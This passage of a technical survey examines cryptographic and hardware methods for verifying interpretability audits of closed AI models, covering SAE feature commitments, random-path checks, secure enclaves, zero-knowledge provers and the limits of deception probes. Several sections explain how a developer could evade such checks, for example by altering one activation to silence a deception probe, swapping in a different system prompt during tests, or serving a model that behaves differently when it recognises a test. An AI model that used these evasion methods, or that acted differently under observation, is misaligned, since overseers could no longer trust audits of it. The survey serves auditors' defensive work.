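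The verifier compares the opened features with reference values from 96 prompts. The score measures how far they differ, in units of the ordinary variation between different software and number formats. The strictest test of such a rule is whether it accepts every honest run and still rejects close imitations:

| Advertised model | Highest score of an honest run | Lowest score of a fine-tuned imitation |
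|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.51 | 4.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.09 | 105.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.09 | 43.7 |

The method used the highest honest score as its limit and rejected all 17 substitutes. These included smaller relatives of the advertised model, unrelated models whose activations were translated by a fitted formula, and models fine-tuned to imitate the expected features. Keeping the record added 18.5% to the running time for a single request and at most 2.1% when the provider handled 32 requests together.

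These results are limited because the commitment does not prove that the features were computed on the text the customer received. A provider can answer with a substitute model and run the advertised model alongside it to produce the committed features. Liu points out that this takes about 97% as long as honest service, so it saves the provider almost no money. But if a developer's deployed model set off the deception probe, a developer that wanted to hide this might pay to run a second model that doesn't, and use it to supply the features.

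Two of the scores Liu reports can't come from the same test. To show that nobody can invent a passing record, Liu calculates that the best score any choice of 32 features could achieve on Qwen3-1.7B is 44. Yet honest runs score 1.51 or less, even though an honest provider also commits to 32 features per position. If the honest runs were compared only with the references for their own prompts, a forger might be able to copy those references, which are public. It is also unclear how the test would treat a customer's ordinary text, whose features would differ from those of the 96 prompts.

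### Why similar checks need an open model

Liu describes two earlier methods that also compare activations, TOPLOC and SVIP. In TOPLOC, the provider supplies a compact hash of its activations that changes little when the activations change little, so small rounding differences don't matter. This adds about 8% to the running time. To check the hash, the verifier has to recompute the activations by running the model on the same text.

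SVIP spares the user that work. It uses a small additional network, trained to perform a secret task on the model's activations, and a trusted intermediary gives users the secrets they need to recognise a correct result. But the user requests the check after receiving the answer, so a provider can answer customers with a cheaper model and run the advertised one only for checks. In Liu's experiments, all 11 substitutes deployed this way passed an SVIP-style test.

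Anyone can rerun the text or train the additional network for an open model, but only the developer or an auditor with privileged access can do so for a closed one. Committed SAE features have the same limitation because the verifier needs reference values from the advertised model. If the developer supplies those values, it could take them from a different model.

The records would be more useful if the developer had to prove in zero knowledge that a random sample of them came from the committed weights. Nobody would then need to obtain the model, and the developer would prove only a small share of its runs.

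### Following one path through the network

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check recorded activations directly against committed weights. The developer commits to the weights in advance, and to all activations of each run. The verifier picks one number in the model's output at random. The developer opens the activations that feed into this number and the weights on those connections, and the verifier uses them to recompute it. The verifier then picks one of the opened activations at random and checks it the same way, moving back one layer at a time until reaching the input.

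Checking single activations scattered across the network would be simpler but less effective. Different models tend to resemble each other in their early layers, so many of those checks would pass even if the output was wrong. A path always includes the late layers and ends at an input that the developer can't change.

The method is extremely fast. Anchuri and colleagues compared it with zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, using the same machine for all the timings:

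| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's extra time | 5.8 milliseconds | 388 seconds |
| Verifier's time | 12 milliseconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Size of proof | 3.4 MB | 183 KB |

The 5.8 milliseconds cover the commitment to the activations. Opening each entry afterwards takes a few thousandths of a millisecond.

Most of the larger proof is activations and weights, which the verifier sees in plain form. The sizes Anchuri and colleagues report imply that one path reveals about 0.8 million weights, or roughly 0.01% of the model. A developer might accept that once, but one path for each of the 3,000 responses in the running example would reveal roughly a quarter of a model that size, even allowing for overlap. The developer could instead prove in zero knowledge that the numbers on the path are consistent with each other. Anchuri and colleagues expect this to be much faster than proving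 the whole run but have not built it.

Their experiments support a limited guarantee that the test catches a developer that runs a clearly different model and commits to that model's activations. Llama-2-7B and its chat version have very similar weights, but on 25 texts their activations differed measurably in every block of layers, with the largest differences near the output. The team also tried to forge activations that would fit both the committed weights and a false output. They checked about 3.5 million paths through these forgeries, and none came close to passing.

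A more careful cheater could alter just one activation. In a layer with 4,096 activations, a random path would find the change with a probability of at most 1 in 4,096. A developer could use this to silence a deception probe by altering a single activation to which the probe gives a large weight, then computing the remaining layers correctly from there. Checking more paths would make detection more likely, but each path would make the proof larger and reveal more weights. Anchuri and colleagues leave open how to protect against arbitrary cheating on language models and how to make the method work without a live verifier.

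If two parties can run the same model, they can settle a disagreement with less computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that accept a result unless somebody disputes it. If there is a dispute, the two sides narrow it to one operation, which a referee checks. This works well for open models, but no independent party can compute a competing result for a closed model.

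### Running the auditor's code in a secure enclave

A secure enclave runs the auditor's code on the real weights without letting the auditor see them. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the operating system can't read it. The chip can also issue a signed certificate of what it loaded. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, says a verifier must check that the certificate's signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the hash of the loaded program matches an approved version, and that the certificate contains a number the verifier has just chosen, so that nobody can reuse an old one.

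Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an audit on this basis:

1. The enclave starts and creates an encryption key. Its certificate shows that the key belongs to an approved program running inside a genuine enclave.
2. The developer encrypts its weights for this key, and the auditor does the same with the test code and test data.
3. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases one overall result.
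4. It publishes a certificate that links the result to hashes of the weights, the code and the data.
5. When customers use the model later, another enclave loads it, checks that the hash of the weights matches the audited one, and certifies each answer.

The last step covers the question of whether customers get the audited model, which a proof about test results leaves open.

The developer doesn't see the test data either, so the auditor can reuse the prompts on the next model, provided the published results don't reveal them.

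The auditor's code could be almost any interpretability tool. Nobody has to turn it into equations first, so an auditor could try one probe, look at the result and try another, or search a whole dictionary of SAE features. The developer would still want to approve the code and limit its output, because a program that can read the weights and return a long file could return the weights themselves.

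Schnabl and colleagues tested their design with Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which ran on ordinary processors without GPUs. They used 500 prompts for each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations:

| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
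| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same processor cores without one, mainly because it needed a larger machine. It cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper gives this figure as 21.7, but that matches the comparison between a GPU and a processor without an enclave. With either figure, most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of as little as 5 times with GPUs that support enclaves. They note that such GPUs could not yet be combined, which ruled out models too large for a single GPU.

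If the 3,000 responses in the running example had 500 tokens each, generating them would take this enclave more than nine days and cost $87, which is affordable for a model of this size.

The lower accuracy in the enclave is partly due to compression. Schnabl and colleagues reduced the weights to 4 bits each to save memory, so they tested a slightly different model from the original. In their design, an enclave compresses the model and certifies which original the compressed version came from. That certificate doesn't show that a probe gives the same results on both versions.

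### Who could forge the certificate

Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, which rests on mathematics that anyone can examine, an enclave's certificate depends on a secret key inside a chip. Anyone who obtains that key can sign a result for a test that never took place, and the forged certificate would look exactly like a real one.

Everyone therefore has to trust the manufacturer. For Nitro enclaves, that is Amazon, which also operates the machines. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several makers, so that each reader can rely on a maker they trust. This makes forgery harder, but it also makes leaks easier because breaking one enclave is enough to expose the weights and test data.

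Rival countries may not trust the hardware even if it comes from several manufacturers. Cankaya doubts that governments would rely on foreign companies to resist pressure from those companies' own authorities, and cites research on sabotaged chips that are almost undetectable even under an electron microscope. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that trustworthy new chips, custom-built for verification, would take six to ten years to develop and install.

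An enclave's security also depends on who owns the machine. Cloud customers use enclaves to protect their data from the company that runs the computer. In an audit, the developer may own the computer and also have the strongest motive to falsify the result. An owner can open the case, attach instruments and practise on identical machines for as long as it likes. Researchers have repeatedly defeated enclaves through physical access and through side effects of their operation.

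An auditor can reduce this risk by insisting on a machine in a data centre the developer doesn't run. But whoever runs that data centre could then use the same kinds of attack to obtain the developer's weights. A guarded site that both sides inspect would protect both, but it would cost more.

An auditor could also combine the methods by exploring the model inside an enclave, where trying a new idea takes little computation, and then asking the developer for a zero-knowledge proof of the few results that the public conclusion depends on. Those results could be trusted even if someone had tampered with the enclave, although the tampering might have caused the auditor to miss others.

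| Option | What stays secret | What a successful check shows | Cost | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of every result | Weights and activations | Every result is correct for the committed weights | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of the runs | Nobody who handles the data, only the cryptography and software |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a random sample | Weights and activations | Few results are false, though a single one may escape | The same per result, but often only a few hundred results | Whoever draws the sample |
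| Repeating a sample in a sealed room | Everything, if the room is secure | Few runs differ from the record | Target of less than 10% of the hardware's price | Each side's own computers, and the guards and inspectors |
| Committed SAE features | Little, since the verifier needs a public model | The record resembles the advertised model's features | At most 2.1% more running time in batches | Whoever supplies the reference values |
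| Random path | All but about 0.8 million weights per path | The run did not come from a clearly different model | 5.8 milliseconds and 3.4 MB per run | Whoever draws the path |
| Secure enclave | Weights and test data | The approved code ran on the stated weights | 2.2 times the price of an ordinary processor | The chip maker, and anyone with physical access |

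## What a valid proof assumes about the model, the software and the cryptography

A program that accepts a proof has checked equations about committed numbers. To apply the result to the model that answers customers, a reader has to assume that the service uses the committed weights and the same arithmetic as the proof, that the software checks the claim the developer announced, and that nobody can break the cryptography. The program can accept the proof even if one of these assumptions is false.

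### Linking the audited model to the one customers use

A commitment fixes one set of weights, but the developer can run another set on its servers. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software behaved differently under test than on the road. In the running example, a developer could prove the deception probe's 1% figure on a well-behaved model and serve a different one.

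The developer can close this gap by also proving some of its customers' answers against the same fingerprint:

1. The developer publishes the fingerprint and proves its audit results against it.
2. Each customer receives a receipt with every answer, which is a signed hash of the prompt and the answer. The developer regularly publishes a hash-tree root that covers all receipts.
3. Someone outside the company then picks receipts at random.
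4. For each one, the developer proves that the committed weights produce this answer from this prompt.

The draw happens after the answers have gone out, so the developer can't reserve the audited model for requests it knows someone will check. Customers already have the prompt and the answer, so they can check the proofs themselves and nobody else needs to read their conversations. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a similar system called IMMACULATE, in which a random share of requests gets a full proof and a hash chain commits to the rest.

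If several hundred such proofs are valid, very few answers can have come from another model. But a single model that recognises tests and behaves differently during them would still pass, because its weights are the same in tests and in normal use. Xia and colleagues also warn that a proof of correct inference does not show that a model of the advertised size produced the output.

### What surrounds the weights

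Besides the model, a service usually includes a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that the provider places before the customer's text. A developer could run the 3,000 test prompts with an instruction to be honest and leave it out for customers. The probe's firing rate might differ between the two, even though the weights are the same. To rule this out, the developer can commit to the system prompt and include its fingerprint in both the audit and the proofs for customers. Customers then know that the instructions are the same, even though they can't read them.

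If an honest provider routes some conversations to a smaller model, those answers will fail the check against the main model's fingerprint, and the provider may look dishonest. The developer could publish a fingerprint for each model and prove which model produced each answer. If the smaller model wrote 5% of the answers, the probe's 1% figure would apply only to the other 95%, and the smaller model would need its own audit.

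Filters cause a similar problem, because when a filter blocks an answer, the customer gets a standard refusal that the model never wrote. The proof then has to show that a committed filter blocked the answer, which takes another model run if the filter is a neural network. If developers publish every model's fingerprint at release, as suggested earlier, customers can also see when an update has made an audit result out of date.

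Cankaya lists a broader rule that governments might agree on. It would require developers to commit to all versions of a model, its scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and memory) and everything else they use to run it.

Current provers cover less than this. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a competing prover, reports that a FlashProve proof covers only one token by default, the model's first choice after a given text. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but uses a looser test than whether each token was the model's first choice. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider has cut short still passes.

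*FlashProve-Next* (2026) tries to extend the proved statement to cover hidden prompts, output-format restrictions, stopping rules, tool calls and earlier conversation turns. Its experiments use models with 0.6 billion to 30 billion weights.

### Integers in the proof, floating point in the service

Most provers work on an integer version of the model, while most services use floating-point numbers, where the result can depend on the order of the additions. For example, BF16, a common 16-bit format, stores about eight significant binary digits, so it can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 therefore rounds back to 256, and so does adding a second 1. Adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. GPUs usually add in a more precise format, which makes this effect smaller.

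The order can change with the software and with the number of requests the GPU processes together. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different activations at different times of day. Solberg points out that one changed token can change everything the model writes after it.

The difference between a floating-point model and its integer version is larger. Sable's integer version and the BF16 original ranked the same token first at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection. For FlashProve, agreement was 93.2% and 90.6% on two sets of text. If mismatches were independent, all the tokens in a 20-token answer would match about 5% of the time for Sable and 14% to 24% for FlashProve. Agreement is probably higher on a model's own answers, which are more predictable than text written by people.

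An honest provider that serves the floating-point model would therefore fail many of the random checks on customers' answers. The verifier could accept answers that nearly match, but then a similar model might also pass.

### Why a probe's threshold is sensitive

Small numerical differences matter most for results that depend on a few extreme values. Suppose the probe's readings on the 3,000 responses follow a bell curve, and 30 of them, or 1%, exceed the threshold. If the conversion to integers shifted every reading by a tenth of a standard deviation, that count would rise to about 39 or fall to about 23, depending on the direction of the shift.

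Random errors of that size, equally likely to raise or lower a reading, would matter much less. About 31 responses would exceed the threshold. Errors are more dangerous when they push most readings the same way, which can happen because the developer rounds the weights once and uses the same rounded weights in every run.

The usual quality measures don't reveal such a shift, because a model can keep its test scores while its readings along one direction change. Solberg reports that the integer versions of two Qwen3 models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The developer should therefore run the probe on the same texts in the original and integer versions and publish both counts. A secure enclave could certify this comparison.

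Some conversions also change the coordinates of the activations. Sable rotates them to spread out unusually large values, so the probe's direction must be rotated the same way. For example, the direction $(1,0)$ gives a reading of 3 on the activations $(3,1)$. After a quarter turn, the activations are $(-1,3)$. The old direction now gives $-1$, while the rotated direction $(0,1)$ still gives 3. A proof computed with the unrotated direction could be valid, but the reading it certified would be meaningless.

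### Bringing the two versions together

The most direct solution is to serve customers the integer version. Solberg does this, defining every step in integers, including the random choice of tokens. Using one GPU, Sable proved a run of a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens. Perplexity rose by 8.3%, so the provider has to accept some loss of quality.

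Sable isn't yet suitable for closed models, because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the committed weights.

Proving the floating-point calculation would leave the service unchanged, but has so far been very slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) estimates that proving one block of a language model for a single token would take 33.87 hours, compared with 95 seconds for the integer version. All 48 blocks would take about 67 days. Floating-point proofs take longer because the prover has to show, after each operation, that it shifted the exponent correctly and rounded to the right value, whereas an integer prover can leave most of the rounding until the end of a matrix product.

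Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design for verifying training would avoid most of this work, because the developer proves only randomly chosen entries. The developer would use a zkVM (a prover for general computer programs) with special components for BF16 arithmetic. The zkVM could look up functions such as GELU in a complete table, since a 16-bit format has only 65,536 possible inputs.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues fix which GPU routines run and the order in which they add numbers, so that repeated runs match the originals bit for bit. In training runs of a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs, these settings increased running time by 1.6% to 8.2%. Most of the extra time came from a part of training that inference doesn't need, so the overhead for an interpretability audit might be lower.

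The method is harder to use when several GPUs share the work of a single layer. Existing settings that make communication between the GPUs repeatable reduce its speed by 64% to 89%, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing a new routine. Xia and colleagues list getting identical results across different hardware as an open problem.

### Does the software check the announced claim?

Allen and colleagues distinguish whether a program produced an output from whether the program does what its user wanted. A proof covers only the first. The announced claim "the probe fires on 1% of responses" could refer to the probe's average reading over a response or its highest, and the equations might include the prompt's tokens by mistake. Someone has to check that the predicate matches the announcement and that the equations match the predicate.

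An error in the equations can be hard to notice. In the earlier rounding example, the prover had to show that 64 was the right result for 63.96 with two comparisons:

$$100\,(2q-1)\le 12{,}792<100\,(2q+1).$$

If a programmer leaves out the second one, $q=64$ still passes, but so does every smaller number. Proofs by honest users keep working, so ordinary tests don't reveal the mistake. A dishonest developer could then lower activations at will.

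Small finite fields make provers faster but are another source of errors. In a field of 101 numbers, 131 and 30 are the same, so a proof that the probe fired 30 times would also be valid if it fired 131 times. Sable's field has about 2 billion numbers, enough for this count. But a lookup argument also counts how often each pair appears, and Sable needs about 700 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens. If a false pair appeared exactly as many times as there are numbers in the field, its count would be zero in the field's arithmetic, and the check would miss it. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups too small for this to happen.

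An implementation can also lack an important check. The refactored zkLLM code that Xia and colleagues tested rejected shortened inputs, damaged activations and incomplete weight files, but accepted changed weights. An auditor who relied on that code could not tell which weights the developer had used. Auditors can look for such gaps by changing one part of a valid proof at a time and seeing whether the verifier rejects it.

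If the equations and the checking program are correct, even a proving program designed to cheat cannot get a false claim accepted, so outsiders mainly need to inspect the equations and the checking program. But an error in the proving program can leak the developer's weights, so the developer has to inspect that program.

### Proofs about the proof software

Formal verification can replace some of this inspection. Programmers describe mathematically what the software should do and prove that it does it, and another program checks the proof. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge.

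According to Pogorelec, FlashProve has two verifiers. One, written in Lean, is slow but proven to accept only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The other, written in C++, is for everyday use, and the two agreed on every test proof. The team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, and someone has to compare the Lean statements with the intended claims by hand. The prover has not been formally verified.

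Formal verification has found errors that experts missed. Succinct, a company that builds provers, describes one in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. Its researchers had claimed in a 30-page paper that a protocol leaked nothing. The formal proof showed that the protocol was only statistically zero-knowledge, which allows a negligible leak, and that even this held only if the verifier followed the rules.

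A verified component can also give a misleading impression of the whole system. In October 2025, Succinct announced that it was working with another company to verify the core parts of its prover, SP1 Hypercube. Gunton later described known limits of that work and further gaps that had since been found.

Lean also had errors. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have become very effective at finding flaws in software, including the part of Lean that checks proofs. After two reports of such flaws in August, Lean added four more proof checkers that users can run alongside the official one. One of them has a proof of consistency, which Claude wrote under human supervision.

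*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, narrows the gap between a verified protocol and the code that runs. It proves security properties of the messaging app Signal's software library directly for the library's machine code. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that define the security properties and the processor's behaviour. The same approach could be used to verify the program that checks a neural-network prover's proofs.

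### Who made the public parameters

KZG requires a trusted setup, which creates its public parameters from a secret number. DeepProve uses a variant of KZG, so its proofs can be trusted only if someone destroyed that number.

A small example shows why the secret is dangerous. Suppose the prover has committed to the polynomial $f(X)=X^2+1$ and wants to show that $f(2)=5$. If this is true, $f(X)-5$ is divisible by $X-2$, and the prover supplies a commitment to the quotient, $X+2$. The verifier checks

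$$f(s)-5=(s-2)\,q(s)$$

at the secret point $s$. The parameters make this possible without revealing $s$.

For the false claim that $f(2)=6$, no polynomial $q$ satisfies the equation. But someone who knows that $s$ is 4 needs only a number $q$ with $17-6=(4-2)\,q$. Modulo 101 that number is 56, and with it the verifier would accept the false claim.

Many people can take part in the setup, each mixing in a secret number. Nobody can reconstruct $s$ unless all of them keep or share their numbers, so a reader only has to believe that one participant was honest. If the developer generates the parameters alone, outsiders have no protection. An auditor should either take part or insist on parameters from a setup with many independent participants.

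Some systems, such as Groth16, need a new setup for every set of equations. This would be a nuisance in an interpretability audit, where the auditor may want to change the probe or the formula. Hyrax and hash-based commitments avoid the problem. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* also presents a system without a trusted setup.

### The hash that replaces the verifier

Non-interactive proofs assume that the output of a hash function is as good as a verifier's random numbers. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that this assumption can fail for a standard type of proof system, allowing someone to prove a false statement.

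Prover designers still use the Fiat–Shamir technique. Solberg's security analysis of Sable, for example, makes the usual assumption that the hash function is perfectly random. An auditor who doesn't want to rely on that assumption can run the proof interactively, but the result then convinces only those who trust the auditor not to have colluded with the developer in choosing the random numbers.

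### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were mathematical and had always existed.

The two companies did not name any algorithm and are not publishing their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the US standards agency NIST's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

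The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that three US government bodies said on 2 December that they saw no immediate and widespread threat from the flaws. But in a separate notice that day, the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information.

The joint statement doesn't mention proof systems or specify whether elliptic curves are affected, so we can't conclude from it whether someone can forge the proofs described here. The NIST standards cover encryption and digital signatures, and a proof system can fail even if those are secure.

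The announcement does reveal a problem with assuming that provers know only published attacks. Soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power, and cryptographers use published attacks to judge which forgeries are feasible. In an AI audit, however, the prover may be a company whose unreleased models find attacks that nobody has published. The auditor, not the developer, should therefore choose the proof system. For the most important results, it could ask for two proofs that rest on different mathematics.

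### Elliptic curves, hashes and what a break would expose

Most provers for language models base their commitments on elliptic curves. These commitments are secure as long as nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find how many times to add a point on the curve to itself to reach another given point. A large enough quantum computer could do this with a known algorithm. Hash-based commitments rely instead on the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash, which known quantum algorithms make only moderately easier.

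| System | Basis of the commitment | Secret setup |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Elliptic curve, Hyrax-style | No |
| zkGPT | Elliptic curve, Hyrax | No |
| VeriLoRA | Elliptic curve, Hyrax-style | No |
| DeepProve | Elliptic curve, a variant of KZG | Yes |
| FlashProve | Hashes and error-correcting codes | No |
| Sable | Hashes and error-correcting codes | No |

In their November study, Xia and colleagues found no public hash-based prover that could handle a large language model from start to finish. FlashProve and Sable, both released that month, can do so. Hash-based proofs are larger, though. When Xia and colleagues proved the same transformer block with both types of commitment, the hash-based proof was about seven times as large, but it took about a third less time to produce and about 60% less time to check. The two versions used different finite fields, so not all of the difference is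 due to the commitments.

Breaking a commitment would not necessarily expose the weights. Hyrax uses commitments of the form $C=mG+\rho H$, where $m$ is the secret number, $\rho$ is a random number, and $G$ and $H$ are public points on the curve. Nobody is supposed to know how many times one has to add $G$ to itself to reach $H$. Suppose someone finds out that $H$ is 7 times $G$. Replacing $G$ with 1 and calculating modulo 101, the commitment becomes

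$$C=m+7\rho.$$

$C$ is 75 when $m=5$ and $\rho=10$, and also when $m=40$ and $\rho=5$. Every other value of $m$ also has a $\rho$ that gives 75. Cryptographers call such a commitment perfectly hiding, because even unlimited computing power can't reveal which $m$ the prover used.

However, someone who knows the 7 can calculate a matching $\rho$ for any value. A developer who knew it could publish a fingerprint and later open it to whatever weights pass the audit. Breaking the curve would therefore make false proofs possible but would not reveal the original weights.

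No commitment can avoid this trade-off completely. If a fingerprint could stand for any value, a second opening exists, and only the difficulty of finding it protects the verifier. The weights stay hidden only if the rest of the proof hides them equally well. An attack on the encryption of the developer's servers could expose the weights regardless of the proof system.

Someone who breaks a curve in the future can't change a proof that others already hold, so the proof remains good evidence if a trustworthy public record shows that it existed before anyone could forge it. After a break, people have to judge undated proofs by other means. Dating a proof doesn't help if the developer already secretly knew of the weakness.

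A developer that uses an elliptic-curve prover today can prepare for this by publishing a second, hash-based fingerprint of the model's weights. It would also have to prove, while the curve is still secure, that both fingerprints come from the same weights. It could then repeat important results later with a hash-based prover, and readers would know that they concerned the original model.

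## What an auditor judges that a proof does not settle

If the service runs the committed weights, the software checks the right equations, and nobody has broken the cryptography, readers can accept the developer's number as correct. But the developer's description of that number can still mislead them.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

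A valid zero-knowledge proof could have shown that the indicator was below 2 while hiding that it was 1.97, which would have left readers just as badly informed.

### From a firing rate to a claim about deception

The developer in the running example wants readers to conclude that its model rarely deceives. Its argument goes like this:

1. The probe fired on 1% of the responses.
2. The probe detects deception.
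3. Therefore, the model rarely deceives.

Cryptography can prove the first line. The second is too vague to prove, because every probe misses some deceptive responses and flags some honest ones. Let $s$ be the share of deceptive responses that the probe catches and $f$ the share of honest responses that it flags by mistake. If a fraction $d$ of all responses is deceptive, the probe fires on a fraction

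$$s\,d+f\,(1-d).$$

Setting this equal to 1% and solving for $d$ gives very different answers for different probes:

| Deceptive responses caught | Honest responses flagged | Share of responses that are deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 0% | 5% |
| 5% | 0% | 20% |
| 90% | 1% | 0% |

The same proved count of 30 therefore fits a model that never deceives and a model that deceives in a fifth of its answers.

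As suggested earlier, the developer can prove $s$ and $f$ for a set of labelled transcripts. But the easiest way to produce those transcripts is to write lies by hand or instruct the model to lie. If the probe catches 90% of these staged lies but only 5% of the lies the model tells unprompted, the proof will certify the 90% figure even though the conclusion depends on the 5%. Unprompted lies are hard to collect and label, because anyone who could recognise them reliably would have little need for the probe.

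### How far probes and features can be trusted

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so nobody can check the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether SAEs are at least useful. They trained probes for 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. Some probes read the model's activations directly and others read SAE features.

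When they let a selection procedure pick the most promising method for each of the 113 questions, it picked an SAE probe for 14, and average performance was slightly lower than when no SAE probes were available. They also tried eight datasets in which the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language or by naming cartoon characters instead of historical figures. SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones on these datasets. A deception probe built from features with readable names is therefore not automatically more reliable than one built from raw activations, and an auditor would want to see either kind tested on texts unlike those used to build it.

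The features themselves can depend on the random starting point of training. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the same model several times from different random starting points and examined the 50 features whose removal did the most damage. These features were less reproducible than features picked at random. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 had no close match in a second run. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 had no close match, compared with 19 to 27 for 50 random features.

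Delisle and Tan traced this to a single direction that carries 70–99.9% of the variation in the activations of the middle layers. Each training run rebuilds that direction from a different set of features. Removing the direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of top features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Two Gemma models never had the problem.

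The same dominant direction can make a reconstruction error look tiny. For Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the variation overall, well within the 10% error limit used earlier as a provable condition, but they left 33% of the variation outside that direction unexplained. A developer could prove the 33% figure almost as easily, but somebody would have to know to ask for it.

### How far the labels can be trusted

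A dictionary has thousands of features, so researchers usually have one language model write an explanation of each feature and a second model grade it. In one common method, the grader sees short texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 stored grading runs for 500 randomly chosen features of a small GPT-2 model.

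The software that prepared the texts had cut most of them so that the feature's strongest activation fell on the middle token. Chen tried a rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. The rule's balanced accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the explanations and 50% for guessing. The stored runs don't include the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code. With randomly placed marks on the texts where the feature was inactive, the rule still got 88.0%.

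The graders may not have been using the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. The explanations do contain some information. On ordinary texts cut at random places, one grading model's predictions correlated at 0.33 with the real activations when it read the right explanations, and at 0.01 when Chen shuffled them. But a score of 84% is hard to interpret without knowing what a rule that ignores the explanation would score. If a developer proved that its label "deception" had earned such a score, an auditor would need to ask for that comparison.

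### Whether suppressing a direction tests anything

The developer's second announcement was that suppressing the direction for "this is a test" hardly changes the rate of harmful actions. This claim has a similar weakness. The developer found the direction by observing activations on different prompts, and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that such evidence generally cannot determine what an intervention will do.

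For example, suppose two activations $x$ and $y$ are equal on every natural text. A model that outputs $2x$ and a model that outputs $x+y$ then behave identically on all natural text, so no amount of it can distinguish them. But if someone adds 1 to $y$, the first model's output stays the same and the second's rises by 1.

Guo and colleagues also found such gaps in practice. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. Removing the feature that came 23rd in a standard ranking raised this to 40.3%. Removing the top-ranked feature disturbed the activations four times as much but barely changed the probability. They picked this example after the fact to illustrate the point.

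One experiment compared two ways of predicting whether removing a feature would raise or lower a model's output, using four pairs of models and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Predictions from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each activation, had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, while predictions from a linear probe did in only 17–35%. The probe's accuracy can fall below 50% because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change when the feature fires only on earlier tokens.

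A rise of less than 2 percentage points could therefore mean either that the model's good behaviour doesn't depend on suspecting a test, or that the developer suppressed a direction that merely accompanies the suspicion. An auditor could ask for a positive control, such as evidence that the model treats obvious tests as real once the direction is gone. The developer could prove the result of that control too, but the auditor would have to judge whether it was convincing.

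### Reporting only the favourable results

Suppose a developer runs 20 tests that reveal nothing about its model, and each has a 5% chance of giving a favourable result by luck. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one does so is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

A developer who runs 20 tests can publish the one favourable result with a valid proof and leave out the other 19. This is easy to do in interpretability, where 32 layers, five ways of finding a direction and three thresholds already give the developer 480 probes to choose from.

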